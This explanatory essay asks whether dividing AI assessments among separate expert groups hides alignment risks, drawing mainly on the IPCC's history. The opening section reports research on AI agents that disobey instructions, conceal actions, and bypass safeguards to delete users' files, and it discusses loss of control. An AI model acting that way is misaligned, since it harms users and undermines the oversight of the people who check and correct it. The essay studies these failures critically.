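# Does dividing AI assessment into capabilities, impacts and ethics hide alignment risks?

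## Working groups, alignment risks and what it means to hide a risk

A scientific assessment is a review in which appointed experts tell governments what published research shows about a subject. Several bodies now write such assessments of artificial intelligence (AI), and they often assign technical capabilities to one group of experts, economic and social impacts to another, and ethics and governance to a third. Some division is hard to avoid because nobody is an expert in all of these fields. But a risk that arises only where two of the subjects meet, such as when an unreliable system does work that an economy depends on, may fall outside what any one group considers its responsibility.

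In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published preliminary findings arranged by domain, which contain a small example of this. The economics section collects forecasts of what AI will add to output. Cautious forecasters expect productivity to rise by less than 1% over ten years. Others expect gross domestic product to end up 5% to 7% higher over the same period, and in one scenario of full automation output grows roughly tenfold. The panel expects the size of the gains to depend partly on how well AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal) learn to do office work with little or no supervision. Elsewhere in the report, it warns that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating.

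The panel did not work out how the warning affects the forecasts. If an agent deletes the wrong files, somebody has to spend time restoring them, and a firm that fears such an accident will pay people to check the agent's work or leave it switched off. Suppose that an agent saves an hour on each of 100 tasks, that on two of them it does something forbidden which takes ten hours to repair, and that a person spends fifteen minutes checking each task. In this invented example, repairs take 20 hours and checking takes 25, which leaves 55 of the 100 hours saved. The panel added no allowance for disobedience to any of the forecasts, and it attributed the wide spread between them to differing assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks. It did mention the controllability of agents in the same passage of its summary as their economic benefits, and it listed uncertainty about risks among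 the things that slow adoption.

### How the IPCC divides its work

Climate science has a much longer record of divided assessment. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and planners of newer panels treat it as a model. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, written for the designers of a panel on antimicrobial resistance (AMR), lists biodiversity, chemicals and digital technology among the fields where people have looked to the IPCC. The IPCC does no original research. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025), it has 195 member countries, relies on hundreds of volunteer scientists, and completed six assessment reports between 1990 and 2023.

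Three working groups do most of the IPCC's writing, each covering one part of the subject and drafting its own text. Working Group I assesses the physical science of climate change, Working Group II assesses impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III assesses mitigation, meaning ways to reduce emissions. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024), which draws on five years of observation and more than 200 interviews, describes the first group as mostly physical scientists, the second as a mixture of social and physical scientists, and the third as mainly quantitative social scientists and engineers.

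The work is split to give experts manageable pieces that suit their training. O'Reilly and her co-authors argue that the split also builds in an assumption that physical scientists first establish what the problem is and social scientists then add the human side. The climate doesn't work in that order, because how much the planet warms depends on what people burn, which depends partly on how they respond to warming. An AI assessment that runs from capabilities to impacts to governance has a similar order built in, even though how much control people keep over AI systems depends in part on how firms choose to use them.

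An assessment cycle takes five to seven years. Governments decide which reports they want, elect the scientists who will lead the groups, and agree the outlines. The leaders select authors, mostly from lists of government nominees, and the authors draft and revise the reports through three stages of review by experts and governments. Government delegates then approve each group's summary for policymakers line by line. Authors produce a synthesis report, which combines the three groups' findings, only after these steps are complete. In the sixth cycle, governments approved the physical science report in August 2021, the impacts report in February 2022 and the mitigation report that spring. The synthesis followed in March 2023, nineteen months after the first report, partly because its production ran late.

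Each IPCC working group lasts for only one assessment cycle. *Back to basics for the IPCC* (Slade, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), written by former members of the small offices that support the report authors, likens each group to a franchise of about seven years. The old group dissolves, new leadership sets up a new office, and historically very few staff have carried over. What the groups learn about working with each other in one cycle can easily be lost before the next.

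### Agents, alignment, loss of control and oversight

The panel defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal. A system that receives a budget and a date, compares hotels, books one and pays for it is an agent in this sense, while a chatbot that only suggests hotels is not.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. An agent that is told to tidy an inbox and delete nothing without asking, but deletes two hundred emails, is misaligned. If it instead filed an invoice under the wrong month because it misread the date, the fault would lie in its ability. The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart from outside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict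 with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An agent can therefore do what its user intends and still be misaligned with what other people intend.

The inbox example resembles real incidents. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on the social network X. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a system appeared to act against its user's or developer's wishes, to conceal something, or both. Some systems disregarded direct instructions, and some coding agents bypassed safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose 1.7-fold, so more posting is unlikely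 to explain the whole increase. The study detected no catastrophic incident. Because it captures only what people noticed and chose to post, it can establish that such behaviour happens outside the laboratory but not the share of tasks on which it happens. An entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), also describes deleted emails and files, but it summarises the same study and adds no new evidence.

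Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. Suppose a wholesaler's ordering agent keeps buying stock after the manager tells it to stop, because it has also been running from a second account that nobody knew about. The wholesaler can still ask its bank to block the payments. Bengio and his co-authors reserve the term "loss of control scenario" for cases in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. They also describe a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, even though no system resists them. The wholesaler would be in this position if it could still stop the agent but no longer had any employees who knew how to order stock.

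Oversight is how people check, correct and stop an AI system. For example, a bank may let an AI agent prepare payments but require a clerk to approve each one before the money moves, which specialists call having a human in the loop. How well this works depends on whether the clerk has the time and knowledge to spot a bad payment. The UN panel cautioned that adding human reviewers, whether they check only the finished work or each stage of it, does not guarantee better results, and that oversight is not yet a measurable requirement.

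### Four forms of hidden risk

The wholesaler with nobody left who can order stock is an example of a cross-cutting risk, one whose size depends on facts studied by two or more working groups. Economists know how quickly firms replace staff with agents, while engineers know how often agents fail and how hard they are to stop. Neither group alone can say how many firms would be stranded if they had to switch their agents off.

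Such a risk becomes a hidden risk when an assessment fails to bring it out although its groups, taken together, had the evidence. Nobody need have intended to conceal anything. It can happen in four ways, for which the examples below are invented:

- Every group omits the risk. Engineers leave out what a hospital does when it must switch off the agent that draws up its rotas, because staffing is not engineering, and economists leave it out because switching off software is not economics.
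- One group assumes the risk away because it thinks another has it covered. Economists forecast the savings from agents on the footing that agents do as they are told, and trust the safety experts to deal with the rest.
- The groups state their parts of the risk in terms that nobody can combine. Engineers give the percentage of laboratory tests in which agents broke a rule, economists give a percentage of national income, and no figure connects a test to a working day.
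- A group reports the risk too late. Evidence that human checkers miss most of an agent's errors appears a year after governments have approved a chapter that relies on human checkers.

Omission is the hardest of these to document because there is no sentence to cite. An assumption usually leaves a trace, even if it is only a number in someone's model. In every case, a risk counts as hidden only if the groups collectively had the evidence for it. Without that condition, any risk that later came true would count as hidden, and the idea would explain nothing.

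### When the division is to blame

Separate groups are the cause of a hidden risk only if one group had the evidence in time, another needed it, and it never reached that second group. Each condition can be checked, at least in principle. Publication dates and citations show what a group knew and when. To test whether the second group needed the evidence, a reviewer can add it to that group's analysis and see whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the gap did no harm. Drafts and review comments may show whether the evidence arrived. If the second group considered the evidence and set it aside, it may have judged badly, but the separation between groups was not the cause.

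Three rival explanations could account for the same omission, and one is that there is too little research. An assessment cannot report results that nobody has produced. The UN panel listed several questions it could not answer confidently, including whether gains on single tasks add up to gains for whole economies and whether AI governance instruments work in practice. Merging the panel's domains would not have answered either question.

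Political pressure can also keep a finding from the reader, even after it has crossed from one group to another. Hughes notes that line-by-line approval has led governments to reword and remove parts of IPCC summaries. Politics can also delay an assessment. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments at the IPCC's October meeting in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the next three reports should appear. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, traces the disagreement to whether all three should come out in 2028, to feed into the next global stocktake of progress under the Paris climate agreement, or more slowly over 2028 and 2029. A resumed session in early December settled the 2027 budget but postponed the timeline decision again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*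 (2026).

The dispute affects coordination as well as punctuality. One of the four schedules that delegates considered in October leaves two months between the physical science report and the impacts report, and another leaves eleven. If a finding from the first report doesn't reach the second within two months, the failure is due partly to the schedule governments chose and partly to the division into working groups.

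Lack of time can also have more ordinary causes. Slade and his co-authors describe unpaid authors facing a fast-growing literature, more review comments with each round, and longer working hours than their health could bear. They also list the demand for more coordination between IPCC reports as a pressure. Overwork complicates the test, because divided groups need time to talk to each other, and overworked authors may well cut that time first. The location of mistakes may help to separate the causes. Haste should produce mistakes everywhere, including deep inside a group's own subject, whereas a harmful division should produce them mainly where subjects meet. Political interference would show up as a passage that was in the draft but is missing from the approved summary.

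By this standard, the productivity forecasts of July 2026 are weak evidence against dividing the work. The panel knew that agents sometimes disobey, and at least some of the forecasts would probably be lower if they allowed for it. But counts of incidents that users chose to post do not give a rate of disobedience per task, and without a rate of that kind, a panel that reviews existing research cannot report how much to adjust the forecasts. The warning about disobedience does appear in the summary of the same report. However, the panel's economic findings do not say that the forecasts make no allowance for disobedient agents, although saying so would have required no new research.

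## How the IPCC's groups stated uncertainty differently and let an error through

To estimate how much harm climate change may do, a government has to combine findings from all three IPCC working groups, so it needs to know how sure each group is of its findings. In the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007, the groups expressed their certainty on different scales, and readers had no way to convert one into another. The same report contained a false claim that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The division into groups partly explains the problem with the scales. The review comments point to a different cause for the glacier error, even though experts on impacts were writing about ice.

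### Three scales in one report

The IPCC had tried to prevent the inconsistency by giving authors common guidance on uncertainty, first for the Third Assessment Report of 2001, but with limited success. The IPCC (2007) acknowledged in the mitigation volume of the fourth report that the physical science and impacts groups had each become consistent internally but not with each other, and that the mitigation authors had not applied the guidance systematically.

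For the fourth report, the IPCC (2005) issued new notes to the authors in all three groups, with three scales to choose from:

- Level of understanding describes in words how much evidence supports a finding and how far experts agree on it.
- Confidence is the authors' estimate of the chance that a statement, model or analysis is correct.
- Likelihood is the probability that a well-defined event has happened or will happen.

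The IPCC asked authors to describe the level of understanding first. They could then use the numerical scales if agreement was high and there was much evidence, "or where otherwise appropriate". That exception left the groups largely free to choose, and each favoured a different scale, according to *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies.

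| Working group | Main scale | Terms and their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Physical science | Likelihood | Virtually certain: over 99%; extremely likely: over 95%; very likely: over 90%; likely: over 66%; more likely than not: over 50%; about as likely as not: 33–66%; unlikely: under 33%; very unlikely: under 10%; extremely unlikely: under 5%; exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |
| Impacts | Confidence | Very high: at least 9 chances in 10 of being correct; high: about 8 in 10; medium: about 5 in 10; low: about 2 in 10; very low: less than 1 in 10 |
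| Mitigation | Level of understanding | High, medium or low agreement, combined with much, medium or limited evidence; no numbers |

Usage was sometimes inconsistent even within a group. The physical scientists added three terms of their own to the likelihood scale ("extremely likely", "more likely than not" and "extremely unlikely"), so an event with a probability of 55% was both more likely than not and about as likely as not. They also occasionally switched to the confidence scale for no obvious reason. Understanding Uncertainty's *Handling uncertainty about climate change*, a commentary from a University of Cambridge programme on risk, compares two of their conclusions, which used phrases with almost the same numerical meaning. They had "very high confidence" that human activities since 1750 had on balance warmed the planet, but they called it "very likely" that greenhouse gases had caused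 most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century.

The mitigation group had considered and rejected the numerical scales. In the summary of the group's report, the IPCC (2007) argued that differences between the groups' disciplines made a common approach "impractical", and that neither likelihood nor confidence could deal with uncertainty about human choices. This argument has some merit. A physicist can estimate the error in a measurement of atmospheric carbon dioxide by repeating it, but nobody can do the same for a carbon tax that no government has yet passed, because its effect depends on how people respond and what engineers invent.

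### Trying to combine three findings

Suppose the finance minister of a coastal African country had read the 2007 report to learn how likely rising seas were to cost the country a great deal, and how much it would cost the world to prevent this. Each working group had published something relevant.

The physical science group had projected warming for a set of emissions scenarios that assumed no climate policy. For each scenario, it found that warming by the end of the century was likely to be between 40% below and 60% above the average of its main climate models. The impacts group had high confidence that rising seas would affect populous, low-lying coasts in Africa towards the end of the century, and that adapting could cost at least 5–10% of gross domestic product (GDP). The mitigation group estimated that efforts to stabilise greenhouse gases would leave global GDP in 2030 between 3% lower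 and slightly higher than otherwise, and labelled this finding "high agreement, medium evidence".

The minister might take "likely" as 66% and "high confidence" as 80%, multiply them, and conclude that there was a 53% chance of a very large bill. That figure would be meaningless because the 66% applies within a single scenario, and the IPCC had given the scenarios no probabilities, so the minister could not tell how likely any amount of warming was overall. The 66% also describes a range of temperatures, not sea level.

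The 80% is no easier to use, because the impacts group did not tie its finding to a particular scenario or sea level. The group may already have allowed for the sea rising less than projected, in which case multiplying would count the same doubt twice. If the group instead took the projected rise for granted, the minister needs a probability for that rise and cannot get it from the temperature range.

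The estimates of what prevention would cost come with no probabilities to multiply by, and the IPCC warned that none could be derived from the mitigation group's scale. The range from a 3% loss to a small gain collects the best estimates of models that rest on different assumptions. The InterAcademy Council cautioned against treating such a range as the prediction interval of one correct model.

Suppose that all three groups had started from the same scenario, as the minister needed. The physical scientists give a 70% probability that the sea will rise by at least half a metre under that scenario. The impacts experts give a 60% probability that adaptation will cost the country at least 5% of its GDP if the sea does rise that far. The minister can now multiply the two probabilities to get a 42% chance of both under that scenario. The mitigation experts can add what it would cost to move the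 world to a scenario with lower emissions. These numbers are invented, and for many real questions the evidence would not support any number.

The risk was hidden here because each group reported its part in terms that nobody could combine. The division of work contributed, since each group chose its own scale and wrote its findings to stand alone. But even with a shared scale, the minister would still have lacked a probability for the scenarios and an estimate of sea level.

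### What the InterAcademy Council found

UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri requested the review in March 2010, after the glacier error became public. A committee of twelve scholars from several countries, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, had about four months to carry it out. They heard from IPCC officials and critics in public sessions, conducted interviews and circulated a questionnaire, and more than 400 people contributed. The committee examined the IPCC's procedures, not the climate science, and judged the assessment process successful overall.

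For its chapter on uncertainty, the committee compared the published summaries with the 2005 guidance. Anyone can repeat that comparison, so this part of the review is more reliable than the parts that rely on the opinions of people who chose to answer a questionnaire.

The impacts group fared worst. It had reported with high confidence that in some African countries, yields from rain-fed farming could fall by up to 50% by 2020, although only a few unpublished studies supported this. The committee added that the words "up to" arguably made the claim certain to be true, since a fall of 1% would satisfy it. The group had also expressed very high confidence that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all European regions, which is hard to dispute and gives a government little information. Its summary listed 71 conclusions about future impacts, many without a date or the climate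 in which they would hold. The committee suspected that authors had felt they needed to include high-confidence statements and had made statements vague so that they would qualify.

These weaknesses arose within the impacts group's own subject, so the boundaries between groups do not explain them. The IPCC had warned authors in 2005 to "avoid trivializing statements just to increase their confidence". But the impacts group's choice of scale made the problem worse. If it had used the mitigation group's labels, readers would have seen at once that the evidence on African harvests was thin.

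The committee criticized the physical science group more mildly. It doubted that the group needed a confidence scale as well as a likelihood scale. For example, one can have very high confidence that two fair dice are extremely unlikely to show two sixes, but it is simpler to say that two sixes are extremely unlikely. The committee also cited research in which people understood words such as "likely" very differently, even with the official definitions in front of them.

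The committee largely accepted the mitigation group's decision to avoid numbers. Of that group's 26 main conclusions, 22 were qualitative, and a probability would have added nothing to, for example, the conclusion that government support is important for new technology. The committee thought the difficulty of modelling human choices also affected the impacts group's work on future damage and adaptation. Requiring every group to give probabilities would have made the report look more consistent, but parts of it would have been more misleading.

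The committee therefore recommended that every group describe the level of understanding in its summaries, and add probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence. It asked authors to print the numerical probabilities next to the words for them and to explain how they reached each rating. These changes would let readers compare the strength of evidence across the three reports, though readers still couldn't multiply one report's rating by another's.

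The committee made suggestions about coordination between the groups but no formal recommendation. It listed the structure of the working groups among several issues on which it had reached no firm conclusion. It suggested that the IPCC might plan subjects that cut across the groups from the start, hold joint meetings, and appoint reviewers from the author teams of other groups. The IPCC might also publish the physical science report a few years before the others, so that the other groups could use its results.

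### The guidance note of 2010

The IPCC had begun to revise its guidance notes before the review appeared. Leaders of the three groups met in California in July 2010 and agreed to rewrite them. In its report on the meeting, the IPCC (2010) conceded that the groups had sometimes used the scales inconsistently and that this had confused readers. It blamed the old notes, which had not distinguished the scales clearly enough. If that is right, the fault lay partly in a document that all the groups shared.

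The result was the IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010), written for the Fifth Assessment Report (AR5) and intended to make the three groups treat uncertainty in the same way. It sets out a sequence of judgments:

1. Authors assess the evidence for a finding by its type, amount, quality and consistency, and call it limited, medium or robust.
2. They judge how far the scientific community agrees, not only their own team, and call the agreement low, medium or high.
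3. If evidence and agreement allow, they combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If the evidence is too thin or the experts too divided, they report only the evidence and agreement.
4. If the evidence also supports a probability, they state a likelihood or give a more exact figure. They should normally have high or very high confidence before they do this, and otherwise they must report the lower confidence alongside the probability.

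Authors must also describe in the chapter how they weighed the evidence, a description the IPCC calls a traceable account. For the claim about African harvests, they would have had to start with the handful of unpublished studies, and could hardly have called that evidence robust.

In the 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about eight chances in ten. Under the new note, confidence is a verbal judgment based on evidence and agreement, with no number attached. Readers are therefore no longer tempted to multiply it by a likelihood, but anyone comparing an old report with a newer one needs to know that the phrase has changed meaning.

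The note also partly addresses the finance minister's problem by allowing authors to write conditional findings, which separate the certainty of an effect from the certainty of its cause. Impacts experts can state how sure they are that a half-metre rise in sea level would flood a port, and leave physical scientists to estimate how probable that rise is. Readers then know that the first judgment doesn't include the second, and can combine them if both groups have given probabilities for the same rise.

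In practice, the groups became more consistent but not uniform. *Medium confusion*, a commentary by the international research network Future Earth on the fifth report, credits the IPCC with applying the same terms across all three groups for the first time. It also observes that the impacts group seldom used the terms for probability, and that adding a confidence scale to separate ratings for evidence and agreement could confuse readers. Scientists who had drafted the note expected the groups to keep favouring different measures because their evidence differs in kind. An impacts group that rarely states probabilities may therefore be following the note correctly, but its findings are still hard to combine with those of the physical scientists.

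### The claim about Himalayan glaciers

The most notorious error of the 2007 report was in the impacts group's chapter on Asia. The authors wrote that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than glaciers anywhere else, and that if this continued, the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 or sooner was very high. In the next sentence they predicted that the glaciers' total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. They cited a 2005 report by the conservation organisation WWF that had not gone through a journal's peer review. The IPCC allowed such sources if authors checked their quality first.

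The IPCC keeps a record of all review comments and the authors' replies, which the InterAcademy Council used to reconstruct what had happened. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. Experts made twelve comments on the section in the second draft, two of which concerned the false claim.

One came from David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University, who noticed that the two sentences contradicted each other: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The writing team later noted that it had missed the chance to clarify this. The other came from Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, who doubted that the claim held for the very large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west of the region. She pointed the team to a 2005 article by Hewitt, which reported that glaciers there were expanding, and to related work of her own. The team replied that it had been unable to get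 the references and would consider them for the final version, but it left the text unchanged.

The Indian government objected too. In a comment on the draft summary for policymakers, it called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked for it to be supported with a reference or deleted. The team cut and reworded that part of the summary, but the 2035 date stayed in the chapter.

Specialists in the physical science group could probably have caught the mistake, since that group covers the study of ice and its 2007 summary dealt with observed changes in the frozen parts of the planet. The error also occurred where the two groups' subjects overlap, which is where one would expect a harmful division to produce errors. The council did not report whether anyone from the physical science group had read the passage.

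But the separation of the groups was not to blame, because the evidence reached the people who needed it. A reviewer told the Asia authors about a published article that contradicted them, while there was still time to correct the text. They failed to obtain the article, and the review editors, whose job was to make sure that authors dealt with such comments, did not follow up. Saltz's objection required no knowledge of glaciers. A glaciologist from the other group might have carried more weight or already had the article, but the authors and editors had a warning on record and did not act on it.

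The council drew much the same conclusion. It faulted the authors for not considering the comments carefully or checking the WWF report well enough, and the review editors for not insisting that they do so. It also described conditions in which comments could easily be missed. The Asia chapter alone received 882 expert comments on its first draft and 671 from experts and governments on its second, and all the authors worked to a tight schedule. The IPCC also chose authors for regional chapters mostly from the region concerned, which sometimes excluded leading experts who lived elsewhere.

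The IPCC's leaders focused on the same weakness in their reply to the council, *Comments on the Report on Climate Change Assessments* (2010). For the fifth report, they selected review editors at the same time as authors, assigned three or more to many chapters, and planned training to make clear that editors had authority to insist on changes.

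## How untested assumptions passed between the IPCC's groups

Review editors can insist that authors answer a comment, but they can do little about an assumption nobody comments on. Much of what one IPCC working group takes from another is an input to a calculation, such as the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2060, which readers of the finished chapter may never notice. Three such inputs later drew criticism. Impact studies relied on climate projections that were a generation old, mitigation scenarios depended on removing vast amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, and most of those scenarios left out the economic damage from climate change. The division into groups contributed to these problems, but less than the models and the state of research did.

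### The chain from emissions to impacts

To estimate maize harvests in Kenya in 2080, several kinds of expert have to work in turn. Energy and economic modellers write a scenario, which describes a possible future with figures for population, income and energy use, and calculate the resulting emissions. Other scientists convert those emissions into radiative forcing, the change they cause in the balance between energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, measured in watts per square metre. Climate modellers use the forcing to project temperature and rainfall. Crop scientists need those projections to estimate the harvest.

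Each step can take years, because one discipline has to publish before the next can begin. In 2010, Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, in *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment*, traced the delay for the scenarios from the IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES). Work on them began in 1997 and took about three years. The IPCC assessed the first climate projections based on them in 2001, but could not assess a fuller set, along with impact studies that used them, until 2007. By then climate modellers had a new generation of models, so the 2007 report set their latest projections beside impact studies that relied on older ones.

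Even after ten years, many impact researchers had not adopted the SRES scenarios. The IPCC surveyed 17 chapters of its 2007 impacts report and found only five in which most impact studies used them. In another eleven, a large minority did. The remaining studies used earlier IPCC scenarios, such as a set from 1992, or took their assumptions from elsewhere.

### Starting in the middle

In 2006 the IPCC decided to stop commissioning scenarios and leave the task to researchers, who then redesigned the chain. Moss and his co-authors call the result the parallel process. Researchers began in the middle of the chain, with four levels of radiative forcing, instead of at the start with a story about society. They considered 324 published scenarios, found 32 that met their criteria and could supply the data, and chose one for each level. These four became the representative concentration pathways (RCPs).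 The researchers wanted an even number so that there would be no middle pathway to mistake for a best estimate.

Climate modellers could then start work immediately, while other researchers wrote descriptions of how societies might develop, which became the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs). In a final phase, researchers would pair the modellers' results with these pathways to study impacts, adaptation and mitigation. The pairing is possible because very different societies can cause the same forcing. For example, ten billion people who each emit two tonnes of carbon dioxide a year emit as much as five billion who each emit four.

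Combined scenarios were meant to be ready for the fifth assessment in 2013 and 2014. The RCPs and the climate projections arrived in time, but the SSPs did not. In a report on a meeting of 91 experts who reviewed the experience, the IPCC (2016) described a "generation gap" in the impacts volume, where most references to the RCPs concerned physical changes in the climate and few concerned their effects on people or ecosystems. The delay also affected the mitigation group, which had about 1,200 new scenarios but little systematic variation in how societies developed.

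The gap reappeared in the sixth assessment. The physical science report's chapter *Future Global Climate* drew mainly on results from the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), in which research centres run the same experiments on their climate models. But the modelling studies available to the impacts group relied almost exclusively on the previous round, CMIP5, according to *Scenarios in IPCC assessments* (Pirani, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, 2024).

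| Assessment | Main basis of the physical science group's projections | Main basis of the scenario studies available to the impacts group |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | SRES scenarios in a new generation of climate models | SRES scenarios in older models, and scenarios from 1992 |
| Fifth (2013–14) | RCPs in CMIP5 models | SRES scenarios, completed around 2000 |
| Sixth (2021–22) | SSP-based scenarios in CMIP6 models | CMIP5 models, often with RCPs; some SRES scenarios |

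Under the parallel process, climate modellers no longer had to wait for a finished story about society, but impact researchers still had to wait for the climate models. Researchers eventually produced the planned combinations, and between 2014 and 2019 they published more than 700 studies that paired an SSP with an RCP. Most came too late for the fifth assessment, and by the sixth the physical scientists had newer models.

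### How much the old projections mattered

A government that reads both reports may wrongly assume that the harvests in one follow from the temperatures in the other. The size of the error depends on how far the new projections differ from the old. For a scenario in which forcing reaches about 4.5 watts per square metre, the CMIP5 models gave warming of 1.8–3.3°C by the last two decades of this century, compared with 1850–1900. The CMIP6 models gave 1.9–4.4°C, according to a table that the IPCC prepared for its impacts authors. A crop study based on the older models would have missed the hottest outcomes of the newer ones.

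However, the physical scientists weighed the new results against observed warming and other evidence, and judged a range of 2.1–3.5°C very likely, which is close to the older models' range. Adding the missing evidence would therefore have changed the global temperatures in the crop study only a little, though it might have changed local rainfall more.

The impacts group also found a way to use studies of different ages together. It reported many effects by level of global warming, such as 2°C or 3°C, instead of by scenario and year. If a study finds that a harvest falls by a tenth at 2°C, that finding remains useful when new models change the projected date of that warming.

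This translation has its own problems. The sixth assessment's central estimate for when warming would pass 1.5°C was about ten years earlier than the estimate in a 2018 report. About half of that difference came from a revised estimate of how much the planet had already warmed. That revision does not mean that a town that measures its flood risk against recent conditions will flood five years sooner. Warming levels also don't specify how rich or well prepared a society will be when it reaches them, so impacts authors still need a scenario's socioeconomic assumptions.

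The division between IPCC groups was at most a minor cause of this delay. The impacts authors knew about the new projections and had a table for translating between old and new. They lacked impact studies based on the new projections because researchers had not yet had time to write them. A single group would have had the same literature to assess. The IPCC had also set up a team from all three groups at the start of the sixth assessment to coordinate their use of scenarios, so lack of contact was not the main problem. The delay came from the way results pass between research disciplines, and the IPCC's practice of publishing its reports close together left little time for this.

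The division caused a clearer problem where the mitigation group relied on the physical science group's results. The mitigation authors needed to know how much warming each of more than 2,000 scenarios would cause. Full climate models are too slow for this, so they used emulators, simple models that reproduce the physical scientists' overall assessment. Each time the physical scientists revised that assessment, the emulators needed recalibration. Pirani and her co-authors report that the final versions arrived not long before the mitigation report was due, and that authors had to recalculate figures and revise text several times between drafts. The evidence did arrive, so no risk stayed hidden, but this was partly luck, because the handover might not have been feasible without the extra months that the COVID-19 pandemic added to the schedule.

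### The assumption of large-scale carbon removal

Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) is a way of taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Farmers grow trees or grasses, which absorb the gas. A power station burns them, captures most of the carbon dioxide before it leaves the chimney, and sends it to be stored deep underground. If farming, transport and processing release less carbon dioxide than the power station captures, the air ends up with less than before.

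The mitigation group's scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate. Many of these models calculate the cheapest way to meet a target, discounting future costs. Suppose that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in sixty years' time will cost $200, and that cutting a tonne now costs $50. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later removal counts as spending about $11 today, so a model that minimises cost will select it. These prices are invented, but the arithmetic explains why the models relied so heavily on a technology that hardly anyone had used.

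In *Betting on negative emissions* (2014), Fuss, Canadell and colleagues examined 116 scenarios from the fifth assessment that were consistent with keeping warming below 2°C. In 101 of them, or 87%, the world removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted at some point after 2050, mostly through bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). The share of scenarios that used BECCS at all may have been higher, because a scenario can include it without taking net emissions below zero.

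Scenarios that rely on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) typically assume it will remove about 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100. *Biophysical and economic limits to negative CO2 emissions* (Smith, Davis and colleagues, 2016) estimated that this would require 380 to 700 million hectares of energy crops, roughly one to two times the area of India. That land would have to come from farms, pasture or natural ecosystems.

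Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, made the best-known attack on the assumption. They doubted that so much land would be available without harming food production, and noted that after two decades of research and pilot plants, it was still hard to show that carbon capture at power stations was viable. Their main objection was that if governments cut emissions slowly because they expect to remove carbon later, and the removal then fails, they cannot go back and make the earlier cuts. They called the reliance on removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" for this reason, and because poorer countries that had emitted little would suffer most if it failed.

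The assumption also spread beyond the mitigation group. In the lowest of the four RCPs, forcing peaks at about 3 watts per square metre before 2100 and then declines. The integrated assessment model that produced this pathway used BECCS to bring emissions below zero. Physical scientists fed the resulting concentrations into their climate models and reported how little the planet would warm. They could not use those models to test whether anyone could grow the crops. The impacts group might have asked about this, but the delay in the chain made this second problem harder to see, because most of the scenario studies available to that group used SRES, which assumed no climate policy and so included no crops planted to meet a temperature target.

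Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, focused more on how including BECCS in the scenarios affected politics than on whether it would work. They argued that scenarios can help to create the futures they describe. Once most published routes to 2°C included large carbon removals, governments could treat these as an established option and adopt targets that depended on them, much as a law can assume human oversight that nobody can yet provide. This is plausible but hard to test, because governments had their own reasons to prefer ambitious targets to immediate cuts.

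Modellers had a reasonable defence. They had never presented scenarios as predictions, and Moss and his co-authors had warned that the RCPs were neither forecasts nor policy recommendations. Governments had asked how the world could stay below 2°C, and the models calculated the cheapest ways to do it. Some models also set aside land for food before allocating any to energy crops, so the effects on food were sometimes included.

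Van Vuuren, Stehfest and colleagues later tested whether an integrated assessment model could meet climate targets without carbon removal. In *Alternative pathways to the 1.5 °C target reduce the need for negative emission technologies* (2018), they adjusted the model's assumptions to try lifestyle changes, faster electrification with renewable energy, and deeper cuts in greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. These measures greatly reduced the need for carbon removal but did not eliminate it. The result partly supports both sides, because the earlier scenarios had relied on removal more than they had to, but the targets were hard to meet without any.

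The mitigation group had been open about the assumption. In its 2014 summary, it told governments that scenarios likely to stay below 2°C typically relied on BECCS and planting forests, that the feasible scale of both was uncertain, and that both carried risks. It also reported that, in the few models that could still meet the target without carbon capture and storage, ruling it out raised the cost by a median of 138%. A careful reader could see how much depended on the technology, but not whether there was enough land for it.

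The case for blaming the division is therefore mixed. The second condition of the test holds, because better evidence about land would have changed the conclusions. The first holds only in part. Research on bioenergy and food was available before 2014, but the mitigation group had already reviewed much of it in its own chapter on land, and Smith and his co-authors published their estimates after the report was complete. The main cause was the models' bias toward cheap, late removals, followed by the shortage of research. The division mattered because no group was responsible for checking whether the crops in the scenarios were compatible with food supplies and ecosystems.

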